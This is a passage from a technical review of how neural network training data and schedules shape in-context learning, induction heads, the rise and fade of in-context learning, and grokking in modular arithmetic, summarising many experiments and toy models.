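where $L_{500}$ is the loss at token 500 and the second term is the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A more negative score means that the extra context helps more, and one of the easiest ways to benefit is to copy a name or phrase that has already appeared. The score does not test whether a model can learn a new task from examples.

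Şahin and colleagues also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, and found the same link that Chen, Luo and Pan found. In one of the extra seeds, the ordinary network's score rose sharply to 0.45 by step 1,600, while the HAPAX network's stayed near zero and later became negative. When they used only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary network showed no sudden improvement, and the HAPAX network gained at least as much from the extra context as the ordinary network did.

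The two studies therefore disagree mostly about what counts as in-context learning. Both found that weakening induction heads reduces the benefit of context when much of that benefit comes from copying. Only Şahin and colleagues tested tasks that require a new answer, and their network learned those tasks with far less induction than usual.

Even for copying, Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment doesn't isolate the heads as the cause of the change in ICL score. The samples they added or blocked were highly repetitive, and repetitive text could teach a network to use its context in several ways. The heads and the score could then change together without one causing the other. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden factors like this may remain.

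Ablation studies of finished models don't settle the dispute either. Chen, Luo and Pan cite Crosbie and Shutova, who found that ablating induction heads impairs learning from a few examples. Şahin and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for this kind of learning. Both findings concern networks whose training rewarded copying as usual. A network can rely on induction heads for a task that it would have learned to solve another way if those heads had never formed.

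HAPAX shows that abstractive tasks do not require the sudden formation of many induction heads, at least at the modest accuracies its models reach. It does not show that a network can learn from examples with no induction at all, since one strong matching head and some copying remained. Chen, Luo and Pan's models could provide a further test. If the benefit of context on tokens that copying cannot predict also rose and fell with those models' induction heads, the case that induction heads have a broader role would be much stronger.

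## Why does in-context learning appear and then fade?

HAPAX removed the reward for copying, but most training data reward both copying and recall. Less obvious properties of the data then influence which one a network learns. Chan and colleagues studied these properties with their character task. A network can solve this task by recall, or by copying in "bursty" sequences, where the query's character also appears in the context.

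### Data that favour copying

The researchers changed one property of the data at a time. They tested ICL with new characters labelled 0 or 1, and IWL (recall) with familiar characters that were missing from the context. Four changes increased ICL:

- **More bursty sequences.** The rest of the training data consisted of sequences of randomly chosen characters, where copying rarely helps.
- **More classes of character.** With 90% of sequences bursty, ICL improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. It improved again at 12,800, a number the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images.
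- **Several possible labels for each character.** The label varied between sequences but stayed the same within one.
- **More variation within a class.** ICL was stronger when 20 people's drawings represented each character than when a single image did.

Most of these changes make recall harder. With more classes, each one also appears less often, but that doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to learn by recall even after the same number of appearances per class.

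Chan and colleagues found that networks trained on equally common classes developed either ICL or IWL, but not both, and that skewed class frequencies allowed the two to coexist. They made the frequency of the class with rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ makes all classes equally common. With $\alpha = 1$, close to the skew of word frequencies in natural language, the ten most common of 12,800 classes account for about 29% of appearances. At this setting, the network recalled the labels of the common classes and still used ICL for new ones. With more skew, it lost ICL.

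Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned ICL from these data. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar transition between memorisation and ICL in hardware, using a one-layer transistor circuit in which more classes, bursts and noise all favoured ICL.

All these experiments changed which data the networks were trained on, so they don't test the effect of data order. They also stopped after about 500,000 training steps, which turned out to be too early.

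### What happens with longer training

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps. Their standard network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could solve the whole task with ICL alone. ICL accuracy still declined after reaching a peak, while accuracy on the recall test slowly increased and the training loss continued to fall.

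The data properties that favour ICL mostly changed how strong it became and how long it lasted. More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. More images per class, up to 20, also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images supported ICL better than 1,600 classes of 160. A skew of $\alpha = 1$ greatly delayed the peak and slowed the later decline, while $\alpha = 2$ prevented ICL from forming. Someone comparing models at 500,000 steps could therefore mistake a difference in timing for a lasting difference in mechanism.

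Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and recall compete for space in the residual stream. In wider networks, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. Extra width gave no consistent benefit when they trained networks on data that required ICL, but it did help when the data required recall. Width therefore seems to preserve ICL by giving recall more room rather than by improving copying.

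A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) made ICL last throughout training. Recall faded instead, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than recall does. Too strong a penalty made ICL transient again. The usual sequence, in which a more specific method replaces a general one, is the reverse of grokking, which the next section covers.

### The hybrid strategy

The 2023 tests showed that ICL faded but did not identify the mechanism that replaced it. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a query from the same class as one of them. The dataset had 12,800 classes with 20 images each.

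They followed training with the four out-of-distribution tests described in the first section:

- With the labels replaced by 0 and 1, accuracy rose and later fell, so ICL was transient.
- With the query's character and label both absent from the context, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Even in a run 16 times as long, the network picked the correct label out of 12,800 only 0.08% of the time.
- With the correct label present but next to the wrong character, the network eventually chose the correct one of the two labels 98.7% of the time.
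- With the two labels swapped, the network at first mostly gave the label shown in the context. By the end it gave the label from training.

The final network therefore used the hybrid mechanism, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning, rather than pure recall. ICL and the hybrid were both present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the balance shifted steadily towards the hybrid.

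In both mechanisms, a head in the second layer ends the process by attending to one of the labels and copying it to the output. The mechanisms differ in how that head finds the right label. Suppose character X had the label 24 and Y had 25 during training, but a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X.

1. Under ICL, a first-layer head attends from each label to the character before it. The position of 25 now carries information about X, so the query matches it and the network answers 25.
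2. Under the hybrid, first-layer heads attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think that this produces something like a typical image of the label's usual character. The position of 24 then resembles X, so the network answers 24.

They could not directly verify that the label becomes a typical image, but they had good evidence that the change happened in the first layer. They took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. Once the circuit had first formed, these combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, using ICL at first and the hybrid later. When they instead froze the first layer at a given point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on.

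The researchers confirmed by ablation that the second layer depends on the first in the hybrid strategy. When they removed the first layer's contribution to the second-layer keys, accuracy on the third test fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%, while removing its contribution to the queries lowered it only to 95.4%. A one-layer network can also learn the hybrid, so the strategy does not require this dependence.

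### Staging the two strategies

The shared second layer could explain why ICL appears at all. An induction circuit forms slowly because several parts must develop together. If the network builds the second-layer parts as it gradually develops the hybrid, it only needs to change the first layer to produce ICL.

Singh and colleagues tested this with two datasets. In the ICL-only data, labels changed randomly between sequences, as in their 2024 study of induction heads. In the hybrid-only data, the correct label always appeared next to the wrong character. In some experiments, they transplanted the second layer and output weights into a new network and froze them. In others, they continued training a whole network on different data.

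| Starting weights | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ICL-only | Long plateau |
| Frozen second layer from the end of ordinary training | ICL-only | ICL forms quickly |
| Frozen second layer from hybrid-only training, at about 10–32 million sequences | ICL-only | ICL forms |
| The same, but from earlier or later | ICL-only | ICL does not form |
| Whole network from early in hybrid-only training | Ordinary | ICL appears, then fades |
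| Whole network from late in hybrid-only training | Ordinary | ICL never appears |

The first two rows show that ICL can form more easily when another strategy has already built part of the ICL circuit. But the second-layer weights in row two came from a network that had once used ICL, which might have shaped them. The hybrid-only weights in row three show that this can't be the whole explanation. They worked only when taken from a middle period of training, probably because the second layer was too undeveloped before then and too specialised for the hybrid afterwards.

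The experiments in the last two rows are the closest to a curriculum. They changed both the order of the data and the total exposure, since the staged networks were trained on extra hybrid-only sequences. ICL still formed along the way when the switch to ordinary data came early, but not when it came late. In both cases, the networks ended up with the hybrid.

Two other results support this reading. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never formed, but the hybrid developed almost as usual. Changing the seed that generated and ordered the data made little or no difference to the rise and fall of ICL. This is some evidence that ordinary reshuffling has little effect in this task, although they tried only a few seeds, and the seed changed the sequences as well as their order.

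### A toy loss for cooperation and competition

The researchers summarised these dynamics in a model with four vectors. It extends the three-vector model of induction-head formation from their 2024 paper:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

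The symbol $\otimes$ means taking every product of one entry from each vector, the stars mark target values, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The parts of the loss have the following roles:

- The first bracket contains the error of ICL, which needs $a$, $b$ and $c$. The second factor is the error of the hybrid, which needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. They multiply because either mechanism can solve most of the task alone.
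- The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. Progress on them helps both mechanisms.
- The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both at once, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this competition.
- The constant $\mu$ is a small handicap for ICL. If only ICL has formed, some loss remains. If only the hybrid has formed, the loss is zero.

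In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had 20 entries each and $d$ had 160, which made the hybrid slower to learn. Both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were 0.1. ICL formed first, and then $a$ returned to zero as $d$ approached its target.

A version with single numbers shows why. Let all the targets be 1 and suppose ICL has already formed, so $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$. The loss is then $\mu$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $-2\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, gradient descent therefore increases $d$. As $d$ grows, the competition term pushes $a$ down. The gradient term that would restore $a$ is multiplied by the hybrid's error, so it weakens as that error shrinks. If $b$ and $c$ stay at 1, this continues until $a = 0$ and $d = 1$. If $\mu = 0$, the loss is already zero once ICL has formed, so ICL persists.

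The model explains how a faster mechanism can be replaced by a slightly better one, but ICL's handicap is an assumption. Singh and colleagues looked for its source in the images. ICL must match the query to a different drawing of the same character, which varies from one sequence to the next, whereas the hybrid matches the query to a label that never varies. If the context contained exactly the same image as the query, the handicap should disappear.

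They trained networks on such data, still using 20 images per class, and ICL persisted. On the swapped-label test, the small network came to answer with the label shown in the context. They repeated the test with a 12-layer network and eight labelled examples per sequence. ICL showed no sign of fading in that network either, but this result is less conclusive because ICL had only partly faded in the comparison run.

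Two networks can solve nearly the same task with different mechanisms, one ending with copying and the other with the hybrid. The difference was caused by which images appeared together, not by the order of the sequences or the number of classes. The two networks may not have had exactly equal loss, because exact matches also make copying easier.

The result also explains why variation within classes had mixed effects in the earlier studies. Variation across the whole dataset helps ICL form by making recall harder to learn, but variation between the query and its match makes copying less accurate, so ICL is more likely to fade later.

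### Does the loss of ICL require a penalty on weights?

Nguyen and Reddy explain the rise and fall of ICL with a model in which an attention head copies the label, a feed-forward network recalls it, and their outputs are added together. These two components share no parts. They interact only through the loss, like the two pathways in the linear models described earlier, so ICL never forms if recall succeeds first.

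The number of items needed for ICL then depends on how many it takes to slow memorisation enough for ICL to develop first. Nguyen and Reddy measured how memorisation time grew with the number of items, and used this to predict that the threshold for ICL would grow as the 1.43 power of the context length. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The feed-forward network could memorise all the datasets they measured, up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity did not cause the switch to ICL at around 10,000 items.

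Networks also failed to learn ICL much more often when every context had equal numbers of both labels. Normally, a context contains slightly more of one label, and that label is slightly more likely to be correct, which gives the copying head a weak early signal.

Once ICL has formed, recall continues to improve, but very slowly. Let $w$ be the strength of copying, $c$ a measure of the error that recall would make on its own, and $\lambda$ the penalty on $w$. The loss is approximately

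$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \tfrac12\lambda w^2$$

and it is lowest when $w e^w = c/\lambda$. If $c$ is 1,000 times $\lambda$, the best value of $w$ is about 5.2. If recall improves until $c$ equals $\lambda$, it falls to 0.57, and it continues towards zero as $c$ shrinks further. Without the penalty, $w$ would never fall. In their transformer, ICL faded only when the penalty on the attention head was larger than the one on the feed-forward network.

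This seems to contradict the 2023 results, where ICL faded without any penalty and an overall penalty preserved it. But the two studies partly agree, since Singh and colleagues found that ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers and lasted longer when they penalised the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. Nguyen and Reddy also point out that an overall penalty affects several circuits in ways that are hard to separate.

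The remaining disagreement may come from the data. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context contains an exact copy of the query item. The 2025 experiment suggests that ICL should persist here unless something else weakens it, such as a penalty on attention. In the 2023 experiments, the matching image in the context could differ from the query image, so copying had a disadvantage even without a penalty.

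Neither account of the circuits covers every network. Nguyen and Reddy assume that copying and recall are independent, which is plausible when a feed-forward network can do the recall. The 2025 network had no feed-forward parts, so its attention heads had to carry out both strategies.

### One threshold or two?

Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random processes, each of which moves between ten states with its own fixed probabilities. A network can estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, or it can use the sequence to recognise one of the $K$ training processes and recall that process's probabilities. The second method needs less context but, unlike the first, doesn't work for new processes.

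The outcome depended on $K$:

- Below about 94 processes, the network memorised them and never learned the general method.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, it learned the general method first and later switched to memorisation.
- Above about 7,000, the general method should last indefinitely. This is an extrapolation from how the time before the switch grew with $K$. A second estimate, from the share of processes the network memorised, put the limit near 5,000.

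Two interventions showed that the lower threshold depends on a race between learning the general method and memorising. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network a label for the process that produced the sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. With 94 processes, each of 64 networks that differed only in random seed either learned the general method fairly early or did not learn it within 50,000 steps.

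The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised process into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Nguyen and Reddy's race explanation and the older one based on limited memory may therefore each explain a different boundary.

The circuits changed in the opposite way to those in the 2025 character task. The first layer attended to the previous state both before and after the switch. The second layer went from matching the current state with its earlier occurrences to averaging information across the whole sequence. A feed-forward part then used the average to recall the right probabilities. Strategies may often share a layer, but which layer they share depends on the task and the architecture.

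### Transience without competing circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) questions whether competing circuits are necessary. It uses a regression task that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training sequence uses one of $T$ hidden vectors $\beta$ and shows several inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i = \beta\cdot x_i$ plus noise. The network must predict the output for a new input. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on few vectors memorised them, while those trained on many could handle new vectors.

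The memorising solution estimates $\beta$ as an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\beta^{(t)}}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_i \left(y_i - \beta^{(t)}\cdot x_i\right)^2\right)$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates $\beta$ from the context alone with a slight pull towards zero. Turnbull and Simon count the account of transience that Carroll and colleagues gave in 2025 among those that involve competition between memorising and generalising circuits. They argue instead that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one.

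A case with one-dimensional inputs and two training tasks, $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, makes this easier to see. The memorising formula becomes

$$\hat\beta = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\sum_i x_i y_i\right)$$

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. A model that has learned only its straight-line part makes an estimate proportional to $\sum_i x_i y_i$. Ridge regression makes a similar estimate, so this partly trained model can handle a new task such as $\beta = 0.3$. As the model learns the rest of the curve, it memorises the two training tasks, so its estimates move towards them and it stops generalising to new ones.

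Turnbull and Simon showed that in-context learning can appear and then fade even in models that fit a weighted sum of fixed functions. Such models cannot form new circuits during training, yet their error on new tasks fell and then rose again. Their theory also predicts that memorisation depends on the detailed distribution of the training tasks as well as their number. To test this, they trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different fourth-order statistics, which describe features such as how often extreme values occur. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the fourth-order term to 30% of its usual size delayed memorisation. Without the term, the transformer was still generalising when training ended.

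The result shows that a threshold based only on the number of tasks is incomplete, but it may still be a speed effect, because the theory predicts that even higher-order statistics would eventually cause memorisation. The result also doesn't show that transformers lack competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon measured the transformers' errors but did not examine their components. The 2025 transplants, however, tied the loss of ICL to a specific change in the first layer. A circuit could change in this way while its overall function gradually became more complex.

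### Resetting what the network has stored

If ICL fades because stored associations replace it, repeatedly erasing those associations should preserve it. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested this by resetting a network's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The paper focused on a form of ICL that works even for tokens with random embeddings, about which the network has stored nothing.

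A model can lose the ability to use context for unfamiliar words while keeping ordinary in-context learning. One test used checkpoints of BERT models from three seeds and a probe that distinguished nouns from adjectives in sentences of the form "The *noun* is *adjective*", with random embeddings in place of both words. The probe's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. A small model trained on an artificial version of the task also lost the ability, although in most conditions it continued to use context for familiar words.

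Resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved in-context learning (ICL) for random tokens, but prevented the model from memorising anything useful in the embeddings. Anand and colleagues therefore reset them only during the first part of training. With well-chosen settings, the model later memorised common words and still used context for rare and new ones. L2 regularisation had preserved ordinary ICL in the 2023 experiments, but it did not preserve ICL for random tokens.

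The resets changed the weights, not the data or their order. Their effect lasted after they stopped, unlike that of the early stage of hybrid-only data in the character task. One reason may be that recall could not fully solve the task used with the resets. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, which limited recall to 95% accuracy, so using context could still improve accuracy. Without ambiguous words, the in-context solution did not emerge.

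## Can a data schedule decide between memorising and generalising?

In the character tasks, networks often moved from a general method to one that relied on stored associations. Small networks that learn arithmetic can do the opposite, memorising their training examples first and only much later beginning to answer new questions correctly. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and named it grokking.

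The standard task is modular addition. The network takes two whole numbers below $p$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$, so with $p = 7$ the answer to 4 + 5 is 2. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the original experiment, which uses $p = 97$ and trains on a random half of the 9,409 possible pairs. Accuracy on the other half rises only long after the network has fitted the training pairs.

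*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a small example of why the training pairs can't determine which mechanism forms. Suppose the network trains on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, all modulo 5. A table of the three answers and the rule for addition both have zero training loss, but only the rule gives the answer for an unseen pair, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the general method that a small transformer learns. The network represents numbers as angles and adds the angles:

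1. For some whole number $k$, called a frequency, the network represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi k a/p$, and does the same for $b$. These waves are called Fourier features.
2. It combines them using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, which give the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the sum wraps around at $p$ automatically.
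3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, each unit corresponds to 51.4°. The number 4 becomes 205.7° and 5 becomes 257.1°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. Adding the scores for $k = 2$ raises the correct answer's total to 2 and lowers its neighbours' totals to 0.40. With $p = 113$, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a network needs several frequencies to separate the answers clearly.

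Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by ablating frequencies. They found that the change from memorising to generalising is more gradual than the change in test accuracy. The network first memorises, then slowly builds the rotation circuit while its training accuracy is already perfect, and finally loses the memorising components.

### Why more data favours the general method

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why training would replace a mechanism that already fits every example. Their answer depends on weight decay, which they write as a penalty in the loss:

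$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its prediction loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which raise the weight penalty. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces a given score with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

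A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra pair it stores, while the rotation circuit already handles new pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when both circuits produce equal scores, the memorising circuit incurs a penalty of 0.1 units per pair and the rotation circuit incurs 100 units in total. The memorising circuit's penalty is then lower with 500 pairs, at 50 units, but higher with 2,000 pairs, at 200. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 pairs, the critical dataset size.

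Varma and colleagues tested the assumption that memorising, unlike generalising, requires larger weights as the dataset grows. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score on larger datasets. In networks that used almost only the rotation circuit, dataset size did not affect how large the weights had to be.

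Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but not why generalisation is delayed. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the general one took over late only if it was both more efficient and slower to learn. If both were learned equally fast, test performance improved from the start.

Weight decay does not fully explain grokking, because grokking also occurs without it, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours the general circuit in some other way.

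### Going back to memorising

If the amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, then reducing the data should make a generalising network memorise again. Varma and colleagues tested this by training one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$, then continuing the training on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each.

With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With intermediate subsets, test accuracy settled between these extremes. The strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, barely affected the final accuracy, as the theory predicts, because changing $\alpha$ raises or lowers the penalty on both circuits together. Similar reversals appeared in many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

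This is a clear change in mechanism, and the second stage contained no new examples that could have overwritten the old ones. But the experiment changed exposure as well as order, and the current training data seem to have caused the result. On the smallest subsets, earlier generalisation did not last.

Nearer the critical size, earlier training did affect the result. Networks that had already generalised kept a test accuracy of about 0.7 when trained further on subsets of 800–1,000 pairs. A network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. On the same subset, the networks that had already generalised also always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The earlier stage had therefore led to a better solution that ordinary training had not found.

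Some of this apparent memory may reflect slow learning. The accuracy of one network, trained from random weights on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 0.55 for 10 million epochs, then rose to 1. Varma and colleagues think many of their other partly generalising runs would also have improved with more time.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) explains the reversal as a change in the loss landscape, in which removing examples can make memorisation the best solution. In its experiments near the boundary, training reached the general solution more often with a small learning rate. Larger steps tended to move the weights out of the region that leads to it.

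Training history can also affect a network in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), image classifiers with different training histories reached similar accuracy after a shared final stage, but their deeper layers still represented the images differently. The difference remained in a test with 50,000 updates. It may not mean that the networks learned different mechanisms, since new classifiers trained on either set of representations did about equally well when they had enough data.

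### One set of examples in four orders

Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every weight update, so their examples had no order. LeDoux trained in batches and varied only, or almost only, the order of the examples. The task was addition modulo 9,973, and the training set was 300,000 random pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. A two-layer transformer saw every pair once per epoch, in one of four orders. Each run stopped when test accuracy reached 99.5% or after 5,000 epochs.

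| Order | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | Sorted by the remainder of $a$ after division by 99, then by $a$; the same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487 |
| Fixed random | One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled | A new random order every epoch | Training pairs memorised; 0.30% on the test |
| Target | Sorted by the answer; the same every epoch | 0.01% on the test, and almost no training pairs learned |

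Chance accuracy is 0.01%. The first three networks fitted the training pairs, but only the two trained in a repeated order not sorted by answer generalised. LeDoux attributes this to each batch's effect on the next batch's gradient, which builds up when the order repeats and largely cancels under reshuffling. Sorting by answer also repeats the order, but each batch covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers, so consecutive batches pull the output in conflicting directions.

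The most striking evidence is which frequencies the networks learned. In ordinary training, this depends largely on chance. Varma and colleagues note that the learned frequencies are usually the ones strongest in the initial weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes their emergence as a kind of lottery. With the stride order, frequency 101 was the strongest in the embedding by epoch 3. It was also the strongest for all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of training pairs.

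The frequency 101 is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. At this frequency, adding 99 to a number rotates its angle by 101 × 99 / 9,973 = 1.003 turns, so numbers 99 apart have almost the same angle. The stride order puts these numbers next to each other. A batch of 256 pairs contains eight or nine values of $a$, all within about 8° of one another. LeDoux also ran short tests with strides of 50 and 150. The networks learned frequencies 199 and 66, as the same formula predicts.

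The network then added frequencies by repeated doubling (202, 404, 808 and so on). With the fixed random order, the first dominant frequency was 2,205, which is unrelated to the stride.

### Is order alone responsible?

All four runs used the same training pairs, initial weights and settings, so the result can't be due to some runs having easier or more frequent examples. But changing the order also changed which pairs shared a batch. In the stride run, the first numbers in each batch had nearly the same angle. In the fixed random run, each batch contained the same 256 pairs in every epoch. LeDoux treats the grouping and the sequence as a single variable and leaves separating them to later work. Keeping the batches fixed but shuffling their sequence each epoch would show whether the sequence itself matters.

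LeDoux also used different numbers of seeds, six each for the fixed random and stride orders but only one each for the reshuffled and target orders. All six fixed random runs generalised within 700 epochs, as did five of the stride runs. The sixth stride run stalled at 20–25% test accuracy. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap between 99.5% and 0.30%, but we can't tell from one seed how often reshuffled training would fail.

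It is less clear that reshuffling led to a permanently different mechanism. The reshuffled network had 87% of its squared weights in the feed-forward layers. LeDoux interprets this network as a lookup table, but thinks it was starting to move slowly towards the general solution when training ended. If so, the contrast at epoch 5,000 reflects a very large difference in learning speed. The learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then, so testing what more training could do would have required a new learning-rate schedule.

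An experiment with more training data supports the same conclusion. With $p = 97$ and 2,500 training pairs (26.5% of the total), the network generalised under every order tested. The table gives the average number of epochs over five seeds.

| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

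Here, a fixed order sped up training modestly, reducing the number of epochs by between 9% and 32%, with the largest reduction when weight decay was weakest.

The learned frequencies are better evidence of a lasting difference. The stride and fixed random networks both reached 99.5% accuracy with the same general algorithm, but they used different frequencies, and changing the stride changed the first frequency predictably. The order of the data therefore seems to have determined which version of the algorithm each network learned. This evidence comes mainly from the frequencies in the weights. Removing frequency 101 and its multiples from the trained network would show how much its answers depend on them.

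LeDoux argues that reshuffling causes the entire delay before generalising in this experiment. Reshuffling can't explain grokking in general, because Varma and colleagues' networks, which were trained with no data order, showed the same delay. LeDoux accepts that grokking occurs in such cases and limits the claim to training in batches.

The fixed random result may also depend on the task. LeDoux points out that any fixed order of numbers on a cycle contains some periodic pattern, and that any such pattern can help with modular addition. In most tasks, the order of the examples doesn't match the solution in this way. LeDoux has released the code and data, but no one appears to have published a replication or a critique.

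### Schedules that save time

Most other attempts to make generalisation happen sooner change how much of each kind of data the network sees. The simplest is to supply more examples. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained networks without attention on modular addition and division. Doubling the training data cut the time to generalisation by about three-quarters, whereas doubling the network's width cut it by only about 17%.

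Staging the data has a less consistent effect. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97, at first using only numbers below 5, then raising the limit to 25, 49, 73 and 97 at intervals of 800 epochs. With this schedule, the network generalised sooner in clock time. The other schedules tested gave no detectable benefit. The first stage had at most 25 pairs, so its epochs took much less computation, which could explain some of the time saved.

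Starting with a small dataset can help even when its examples are no easier than the rest. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained repeatedly on small random subsets and then enlarged them. On modular addition and several other tasks, this took less computation than using a large dataset from the start.

Their explanation depends on the size of the output weights, not on the content of the examples. In a two-layer network, the gradient for the input weights is multiplied by the output weights, so small output weights slow the learning of useful features. In any random sample of $N$ examples, inputs and labels are correlated by chance, by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million. Repeating a small sample makes the output weights grow quickly in response to these chance correlations, which speeds up the training of the input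 weights.

If this is right, the labels in the first stage need not be correct. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a small set with random labels before switching to the real task. Random labels gave about the same speed-up as correct ones on two simpler tasks, and also sped up modular addition in a transformer. Changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights in particular layers narrowed the gap between small and large datasets, and sometimes closed it. Better training settings could therefore give the same benefit as the schedule, which makes this an effect on training speed.

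Repetition can also speed up learning by helping attention form. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), the network learned part of the output mapping early from repeated examples. This increased its attention to the relevant token, which helped it learn the rest of the mapping.

### Repetition when fresh data fail

In a harder task, repetition determined whether networks learned at all within the training budget. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied.

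| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Fresh throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on fresh data always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time, rather than memorising examples. Models trained on 10 million examples or fewer overfitted. The comparison is therefore between learning the task and failing to learn it, and Charton and Kempe did not examine the circuits of the models that succeeded.

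Part of the difference was speed. With a budget of 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples reached 99%. None of the models trained on fresh data did, so they either needed an even larger budget or could not learn the task this way.

Charton and Kempe also repeated only part of the data. Showing 25 million examples 18 times each, and another 150 million once, gave 92% accuracy. Choosing the repeated examples carefully, or replacing them during training, didn't improve the result. But the method worked only when batches mixed repeated and fresh examples. How examples are grouped into batches can therefore determine whether a network learns, even when the total exposure is the same. This is another reason to separate batch membership from sequence in LeDoux's experiment.

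### Starting from a network that already generalises

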